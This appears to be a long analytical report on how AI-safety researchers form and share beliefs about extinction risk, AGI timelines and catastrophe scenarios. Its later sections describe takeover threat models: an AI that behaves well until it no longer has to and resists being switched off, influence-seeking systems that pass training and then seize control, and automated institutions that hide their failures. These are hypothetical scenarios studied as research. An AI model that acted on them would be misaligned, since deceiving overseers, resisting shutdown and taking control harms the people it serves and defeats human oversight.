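The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought experts together with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The organisers put people into teams and offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that this design would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and lead the two groups to converge on good estimates.

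Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

The table compares the tournament's estimates with the two surveys.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
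| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament: general existential-risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Tournament: AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament: nuclear and biological-risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament: superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

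The tournament figures in the table count only extinction, so they should be lower than the others even if everyone agreed about the danger. But all the groups in the tournament answered the same question, and the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap well, because experts on nuclear and biological risks gave almost the same answer as experts on AI. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, so the true median could be close to the superforecasters' or to the higher figures in the surveys.

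The experts also had closer ties to the network. Of the experts in all fields, 42% had attended an effective-altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending one meetup doesn't make someone a member, and the organisers may have found many experts through effective-altruist contacts. But the two groups' social ties differ too much for the tournament to be a clean comparison of expertise with forecasting skill. Comparing experts who had been to meetups with experts who hadn't would help, although it couldn't show whether the meetups had changed anyone's views.

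The failure to converge fits selection best of the four processes. The experts and superforecasters arrived with different views and kept them despite months of argument and a financial reason to listen. This counts against the idea that anyone who hears the case for worry at length will accept it. The participants also showed little sign of deference, at least towards strangers from a rival group. But most of them already had careers and settled opinions, whereas the network often recruits students, who may be easier to persuade.

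Neither group has a clearly better record. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The questions covered subjects including progress on AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). These results are a reason not to dismiss the experts as alarmists, but accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of who is right about extinction by 2100.

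### Wide disagreement inside the network in 2021

Average estimates don't show how much the network's members disagree. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or the Future of Humanity Institute, or had recently left OpenAI.

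Bensinger asked respondents how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. A drastic loss of value is much broader than extinction. It could include a comfortable future in which people never achieve most of what they might have, and one respondent said this made the phrase confusing.

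The answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. On the second question, the median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. It was also 26% among all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so these figures are rough, but those five noticeably raised the overall average.

Another survey at about the same time had 75 respondents from a wider range of organisations. They gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though this question also covered deliberate misuse. Only one of the 43 people who named their employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger noted that his survey asked people to write in a number, whereas the other offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

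The differences between organisations could come from selection, because someone who thinks the danger is overwhelming has more reason to join MIRI. They could equally come from persuasion or deference among colleagues. Many respondents said that their numbers were uncertain or might change if they spent longer on the question. Colleagues might easily influence people with such unstable estimates, but the survey has no earlier answers to compare.

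Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the first risk above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who said they worked there, 11 (58%) did. He thought opinion might have changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, and that he might also have been wrong then. He worked at the organisation whose staff were most worried, which may have led him to overestimate concern elsewhere.

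Some of the pressure in these years was towards lower estimates. One participant in the discussion recalled worrying that their honest answers to a 2020 survey of alignment researchers would make the community look strange. They had assigned a 65% probability to things they expected many respected effective altruists to put at only 10%. They had also noticed themselves giving lower estimates in conversation with people whom high ones might put off. Bensinger thought a researcher who called the risk small but worth attention would sound sober, while one who called it large would sound like a doomsday prophet.

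This conformity would make the network seem less worried than it was. Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI suggests that pressure inside a particular group could have the opposite effect. A person could understate the danger to outsiders and overstate it to colleagues, so neither estimate would reliably reflect what they believed.

### Whether people who know the arguments worry more

Many people in the network think that outsiders give low estimates because they haven't studied the arguments. This view has some support, as Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the connection more closely by asking 111 AI experts which safety concepts they knew. About two-thirds of them were academics, and most of the others worked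 in industry or on AI safety.

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among the experts who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

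Experts familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments more often than they reject them. But experts who were already worried had more reason to read about safety and would have learned its vocabulary that way. The correlation could therefore reflect persuasion, selection or both.

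The correlation is harder to interpret because the sample included a small group of safety researchers, no more than about ten, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the study. On a scale from one to five, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and they presumably took the job partly because they were worried. Even a few such people could produce some of the correlation in a sample of this size.

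A public event at Harvard University gives better evidence that worry can come first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members, asked before the event began, gave a median estimate of the risk in the 40–60% range and a mean of 50.5%. The question was adapted from Grace's survey. It added the word "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers, and had people choose from ranges instead of writing a number. Even so, the audience was far more worried before the event than AI researchers in general.

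This supports the view that the network drew people who were already worried when they arrived. It doesn't show that they had always been worried, since books, friends or a student group might have persuaded some of them earlier. The audience's median estimate was also about twice as high as the Summit's, although the Summit was for leaders in the field. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the figures don't suggest that people's estimates simply keep rising the longer they spend in the network.

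Field also tested directly whether a short text could change the experts' beliefs. He randomly gave each expert one of four: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. He asked about the same nine beliefs before and after the reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

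This is weak evidence against persuasion, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text. A student who joins a reading group has weeks to raise objections and hear answers, usually from people who are becoming friends. We can't learn from Field's experiment how that affects a person's estimate, or how much of any change would come from the reading.

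## Short timelines

Timelines are easier to test than estimates of extinction risk, which have no outcomes to be compared with. Someone who gave a date ten years ago was also implying something about what AI would be able to do by now.

The 59 people who answered the Summit's risk question in February 2026 also gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. The dispute over how well these people represent the field applies to these forecasts too.

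Machine-learning researchers expect a longer wait. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round of Katja Grace's survey, in which the median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, only 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% the year before.

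Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. One comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in spring 2026. The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

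| Who | When | What AI would have to do | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Be able to do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Be able to do every task | 2042 |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Be able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Spring 2026 | Beat top experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 |
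| Kokotajlo | Spring 2026 | Be so useful that an AI company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using it to write software | Mid-2028 |
| METR's model | February 2026 | Do 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |

### What the dates refer to

Some of the gaps come from differences in the questions. The Summit's organisers included physical jobs, and one attendee thought that more than a tenth of roles, such as barbers and builders, need a human-like body. If so, machines would have to do some manual jobs to pass 90%. Another attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

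The organisers also told people to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. A hospital might keep its human receptionists for twenty years after a machine could do the job, because patients prefer them or the law requires it. Someone forecasting adoption would then give a date twenty years later than someone forecasting feasibility, even if they agreed about the technology.

A question's wording can change forecasts even when its meaning barely changes. The machine-learning researchers' date for automating every occupation is 56 years later than their date for every task, so people can accurately quote the survey for either an early or a late date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to economic deployment, interpreting the occupation question as requiring it. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable,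 and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large.

Definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel left physical work out of its definition, which should have made its date earlier, yet its median is seventeen years after the Summit's. The panel set a high standard for mental work, but its members probably expect slower progress too. Lee complains that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction.

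### How a date spreads

Few people work out their own date, and even those who do borrow from others. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple version of Kokotajlo's reasoning. He estimates that AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies by a factor of 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expects that gain to double every five months, and thinks the automated coder will arrive when the factor reaches 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of spring 2028.

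Anthropic's surveys of its own staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would have given a date of late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, which gave a later date, partly because he was deferring to two researchers he respects, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who sensed that progress was slower. A reader who adopts his date is therefore partly relying on their judgment.

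On 5 November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how quickly the mood changed. Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra thought some of the evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the community still expected such dangers to be years away.

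These three opinions are not fully independent. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and all three people were among the five that forum users named most often in Clarke's survey of deference. The three were also responding to real evidence, though outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Cotra said the debate needed far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi thought many of the revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

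Opinion in the network can move the other way just as fast. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that belief in short timelines spread quickly through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the end of the year, people's timelines were longer than before those models appeared. Shared news explains some of this, but the facts about AI probably didn't reverse within a year.

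Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive sometimes spread without the reasoning behind them. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they thought being open would influence what others did. Guests could therefore adopt the speakers' view without anyone outside the talk being able to question it.

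### Urgency and careers

Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who replied to him put the chance of AI taking over all AI research within five years at 50%. On that estimate, a five-year doctorate that is useful only once finished loses half its value, while a twelve-week fellowship loses almost nothing. The same reasoning favours posting results on a forum this week over waiting a year for a journal, and moving to Berkeley, where the employers already are, over building a group elsewhere.

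The field's habits fit this reasoning, but it is hard to show that short timelines caused them. William Saunders, Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Kaufman all left or interrupted their studies, though Hobbhahn attributes his decision to a grant and Kaufman attributes his to a fellowship he enjoyed. The Carnegie Mellon student took rapid automation more seriously after the 2026 retreat but still planned to go to graduate school.

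People who expect human-level AI to be decades away have less reason to enter the field. Someone who thinks it will arrive in 2070 can finish a doctorate, spend twenty years on another subject and still be in time. One commenter on the Summit results applied this reasoning to its leaders, arguing that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to make a career of AI safety, so the survey would show early dates even if nobody had influenced anyone.

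Rushing to meet a predicted AGI date can do serious harm if the date is wrong. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI might be too close, but the book came out in time to influence Ryan Kidd of MATS. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a sound plan shouldn't depend on every small revision to timeline estimates. She thinks people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want to have the right answer.

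### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam* in 2019, two years after she left MIRI. She describes an AI organisation that expects AGI within twenty years but keeps many of its reasons secret, because they might help someone build it sooner. A colleague told her this was a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

She argues that funding incentives favour predictions that AGI will arrive soon. A project has to promise a great deal to justify a large grant, and AI projects matter more if AGI is near. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of a rival can also increase funding. Americans started large AI programmes of their own out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of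 1982, which went on to miss most of its goals.

Taylor also looked at how the field treated its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the 1960s, colleagues at MIT avoided having lunch with him in public. When Gary Marcus said that deep learning could not reason, prominent researchers largely accepted the point but complained that he offered no alternative. Taylor saw a bias in expecting critics to bring their own plans for building AGI, because every acceptable criticism then becomes another story about how AGI might arrive.

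She blamed motives that people hide from themselves and, despite the title, did not think most people were lying. She also did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years away.

Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam. He said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, which made business incentives less relevant. Another reader answered that non-profits and universities also benefit when a technology seems to need expert guidance. Alexander thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about a bias towards long timelines. In support, one commenter wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, and that researchers who had lived through earlier funding collapses found such timelines more scientifically respectable.

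The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whom Taylor had quoted as a critic of Marcus, said she had left out the fact that he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was. She apologised and added a note.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some of the secrecy by comparing it to early research on nuclear weapons, when even discussing whether a bomb was possible could have helped someone build one. Another reader suggested that people could publish their predicted dates and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding, which would at least let others see how much they had to take on trust.

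Yudkowsky (2025) made nearly the opposite accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said that Open Philanthropy had chosen whom to fund based on timelines that were much too long, and had not guarded against believing what suited its funders and friends. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed and saw the foundation's reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public. Incentives may well have pushed some groups towards early dates and others towards late ones, but we can't use this kind of argument to determine which date is right if it can explain either error.

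### Old forecasts and the end of 2026

AI now does much of AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only those that take seconds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

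Forecasts from before 2023 came from both inside and outside these networks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents older survey data collected by Müller and Bostrom and records a poll at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the dates that outside researchers forecast in 2016 and 2022. In reply to Yudkowsky, Ord shared the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, and MacAskill recalled what he called the "Great AI Timelines Scare" of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy.

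| Made in | Who | Forecast | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 conference participants | Human-level AI by 2050 | Open |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | AI that can do every task by 2061 | Later respondents gave 2042 |
| 2017 | A couple of leading safety researchers | AGI in about five years | Too early |
| 2017 | Eight dates from the Future of Humanity Institute | AGI between 2024 and 2079, with a median of 2034 | One date has passed |
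| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI in the 2050s | She had moved to 2040 by 2022 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | AI that can do every task by 2059 | Later respondents gave 2042 |

Most of these forecasts are still unresolved. The person whose median was 2024 gave only a 50% chance of AGI by then, so that one miss proves little. But readers can still check the assumptions behind a forecast and see how much the forecaster has since revised it.

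The outside researchers' date shifted by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then moved twelve years earlier in a single year, as ChatGPT spread, and another five in the 2024 round. Their date for automating every occupation moved 66 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. By contrast, the middle date from Ord's exercise is a year later than the Summit's median of 2033. Ord's group was tiny, and he published its dates eight years later to defend his colleagues. Still, the researchers have been moving towards the view that this group already held.

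Cotra's forecast shows insiders making the opposite mistake. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and how fast the effective supply of computation would grow through more hardware and more efficient methods. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. The effective supply grew 10.7-fold a year, while her numbers implied 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Putting the measured growth into an updated version of her model gives a date of about 2030 for a transformative system.

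Cotra used "transformative" to mean AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, who also answered Yudkowsky, thinks a date around 2050 is still reasonable for AI of that kind. Someone can therefore think both that Cotra badly underestimated AI's progress and that her date may turn out right.

The doubts that Arthur took to his MIRI workshop in 2019 have held up less well. He thought companies would not pay for the science that AI still needed, but they have since spent enormous sums on data centres and research. Taylor relied on Marcus's claim that deep learning could not reason, which looks weak now that AI systems can finish research that would take experts days. One participant in the debate over Taylor's essay returned six years later and admitted having badly underestimated AI's practical impact.

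Forecasts over shorter periods show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had written in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group with views common in AI safety, mostly junior professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly about right.

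Insiders have also expected too much too soon. The safety researchers behind the 2017 scare were wrong by at least four years. The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

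Social change has lagged further behind. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Forecasts of powerful AI by 2026 have held up well so far, except where they also predicted that it would have transformed daily life by now.

### How a borrowed belief can be right

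Suppose twenty hikers repeat a snow warning from one companion who has a barometer. Their agreement counts as only one reading, but it may still be a better guide than the independent guesses of twenty strangers looking at a clear sky, because the barometer detects changes in air pressure that the strangers can't see.

MacAskill remembers the people who started the 2017 scare arguing that progress would come mainly from scaling, which means training larger models with more computation. They were wrong about the date but largely right about the mechanism. Someone who simply trusted them would have expected rapid progress for a sound reason, even without being able to explain it.

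The belief that advanced AI would arrive later could also spread socially. A young academic who predicted in 2017 that it would arrive in 2060 might have reasoned their way to that date, or might have learned from senior colleagues that earlier dates sounded like hype. Later dates therefore don't deserve extra trust merely because they came from outside the network.

Even a good source can be wrong, and people who trusted Cotra's forecast in 2020 adopted a date that she soon abandoned. But she had published her assumptions and admitted that she had spent the least time on how fast methods would improve. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist identified that weakness, which later proved to be the main error. The guests at the 2018 talk could not ask outsiders to check its argument in the same way, because the talk was confidential.

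## The focus on a single misaligned agent

People who expect advanced AI soon and think it very dangerous can still disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Critics say the Bay Area networks favoured one scenario, in which an AI system pursues a goal of its own, outwits the people in charge of it and takes control of the world. Thousands of copies of a system count as a single agent in this scenario if they share the goal and act together.

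There are at least three alternatives to the scenario of a single misaligned agent. Many AI systems with different owners could cause harm by competing, trading or fighting, even if none of them aims to. People could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over the work that makes them necessary. Or a small group could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power.

| Picture | Who ends up with power | Would it help if each AI did what its owner wanted? |
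|---|---|---|
| Single misaligned agent | One AI system, or copies acting as one | Yes, this would remove the main cause |
| Many interacting systems | Possibly nobody in particular | Partly, but competition could still push the owners into harmful choices |
| Gradual loss of influence | Companies and states that no longer need people | Partly, for the same reason |
| Seizure of power by people | Whoever gives the AI its orders | No, the plot depends on obedience |

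### How the picture reached recruits

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Yudkowsky's work from 2008 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the conventional accounts of catastrophe, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Bostrom starts with an AI that is good at AI research. It could improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier, so it might get far ahead of every rival before anyone reacted. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, a tendency called instrumental convergence. If it were clever, it would also behave well until it no longer had to.

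The paperclip story also involves one machine with one goal. But *Superintelligence* has a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes, in which no single system becomes dominant, so readers who remember only the single machine have simplified the book.

Many recruits, including Alex Turner, Stephen Casper and Marius Hobbhahn, read it early in their careers. MIRI's own examples were similar. In a talk at Google that appeared on MIRI's blog, the speaker discussed a machine tasked with filling a cauldron, and then the problem of giving it a working suspend button. A machine that cares only about a full cauldron has a reason to keep people away from the button. The example contains one machine for simplicity, much as a physics exercise contains one ball on a slope, but a newcomer could easily take it for a forecast.

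There is less evidence that the workshops taught the single-agent picture. MIRI advertised AIRCS as covering "different people's ideas of where the technical problems are", which doesn't sound like a single doctrine. In *AIRCS Workshop*, the French applicant Arthur recalls telling the staff he agreed that an unaligned AI would be extremely dangerous. Their answers to his doubts were about whether anyone would manage to build one, and he mentions no discussion of how many there would be or who would own them. If he had absorbed the single-agent picture, he probably got it from reading Yudkowsky.

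Buck Shlegeris, who was recruiting for MIRI, gave a talk to Stanford's effective altruism club in January 2020 and published it as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He wrote that very few of the ideas in it were original to him, so it is a reasonable sample of what people around him were thinking. One reader noticed that Shlegeris argued partly that AI would matter because it would become cheap and spread through the economy, yet his case for safety research seemed to tacitly treat AI as "a single monolithic thing" that somebody would build either safely or unsafely.

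### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano thought failure would probably look different and described two problems.

One kind of failure comes from pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can try many messages and see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions drift towards goals they can measure. An automated police force tasked with reducing complaints might suppress them and hide its own failures. People would correct the measures until the system became too complicated for them to follow. Many would be getting richer, and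 thoughtful people would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

Christiano's other problem is that training may produce systems that seek influence. Developers keep whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because pleasing its developers is a good way to get it. Its score won't distinguish it from a system that simply does what people want. Many such systems could work usefully across the economy for years. A war or a cyberattack could then make some of them fail. As the failures spread, the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because they would have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards.

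Christiano's scenario still has much in common with the older picture. His second story ends with misaligned AI in control, and one reader complained that a Vox article had missed this and made the outcome sound too mild. Christiano also wrote that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory. Another reader raised a possibility that could turn a world of many AI systems into a world with one. AI systems might find it much easier than people do to merge or coordinate. A country might then let one AI run its whole economy, and that AI could turn on everyone else. Christiano treated this as one of many things that could make his scenario worse.

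In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the most likely takeover scenarios as ones where very few humans understand the most important domains. People in such a world would already have handed over most decisions, so a takeover would not need a sudden leap by one machine.

### Critch and the production web

Andrew Critch, also an insider, had co-founded CFAR and been a research fellow at MIRI before he set out his disagreement. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) arranged 29 research directions by the number of human parties and AI systems involved. Twelve concern one party delegating to one system, and four concern many of each. According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, success with a single system could do harm by speeding up deployment and so creating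 a world of many systems before anyone had prepared for it.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch also scored research areas by how much they help existential safety. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which tries to work out what a person wants. He gave only 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together, so involving more than one agent wasn't enough to earn a high score. He called the scores entirely subjective.

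His fullest argument is in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, companies start using software that manages staff better than managers do, and firms that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

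Critch then changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers or the banks adapt instead of being left behind, but the story ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his story, competition keeps the process going, so repairing or shutting down one system wouldn't change the outcome. He still considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give individual systems strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce the pressure of competition.

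One reader objected that an aligned company could also automate fully and produce as efficiently as its rivals, while its profits still went to human shareholders. This is a good objection, because the firms in Critch's story have opaque objectives that their boards don't understand, so the story already contains misaligned AI. The disagreement is over whether looking after people makes a company less efficient. If it doesn't, aligned companies can survive the competition, but if it does, they may not.

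Critch complained that the technical researchers who worried about existential risk and those who studied group behaviour among AI systems were almost entirely different people. Another reader thought this was unfair to the first group. Critch credited some of its members with earlier work along his lines, including Scott Alexander's 2016 essay on an economy that runs without humans and a 2017 book by Yudkowsky on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements. The network's best-known writers had therefore thought about failures with no single culprit, but by Critch's account, technical research on them was missing.

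### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give an account of AI risk that involves no scheming AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

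AI could remove the need for human labor. A company that insists on human oversight loses to one that doesn't, and workers who lose their wages also lose their power as consumers. Voters might try to use the state to protect their position, but a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to them, and companies can spend their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer have much say. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

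The paper concludes that people could still lose their influence even if every developer made AI follow its designers' intentions, which is awkward for much of the alignment field. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* questions the assumption, in this and similar accounts, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Millions of people losing their incomes might well interrupt that progress.

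David Krueger co-wrote both *ARCHES* and this paper. Like the people they disagreed with, the dissenters were a small group who had influenced one another, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of names suggests.

### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, who later ran the survey on deference, and his colleagues Carlier and Schuett asked 135 safety and governance researchers how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen. They approached independent researchers and staff at a dozen or so organisations, including MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 people replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then divide the probability among these scenarios:

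- one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in *Superintelligence*;
- many AI systems seek influence and then fail together, as in Christiano's second story;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in his first;
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic;
- someone deliberately misuses AI;
- something else happens.

The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. The typical respondent thus considered a single hostile AI about as likely as any other named scenario. The three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control had a combined median of 50%. Researchers were still very worried about AI with the wrong goals, but most did not expect one system to suddenly overpower everyone.

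Respondents were less settled than the averages suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. The middle half of answers for the single hostile AI ran from 5% to 20%. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey may understate support for the single-agent picture, because few MIRI staff seem to have taken part. But 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. If the network had been steadily teaching people to expect a lone AI, most should have raised their estimates. Respondents were relying on memory, and some may have lowered their estimates only because they came to think another catastrophe would happen first. Still, the result suggests that many researchers arrived with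 the single-agent picture, probably from books, and that their colleagues helped to weaken it.

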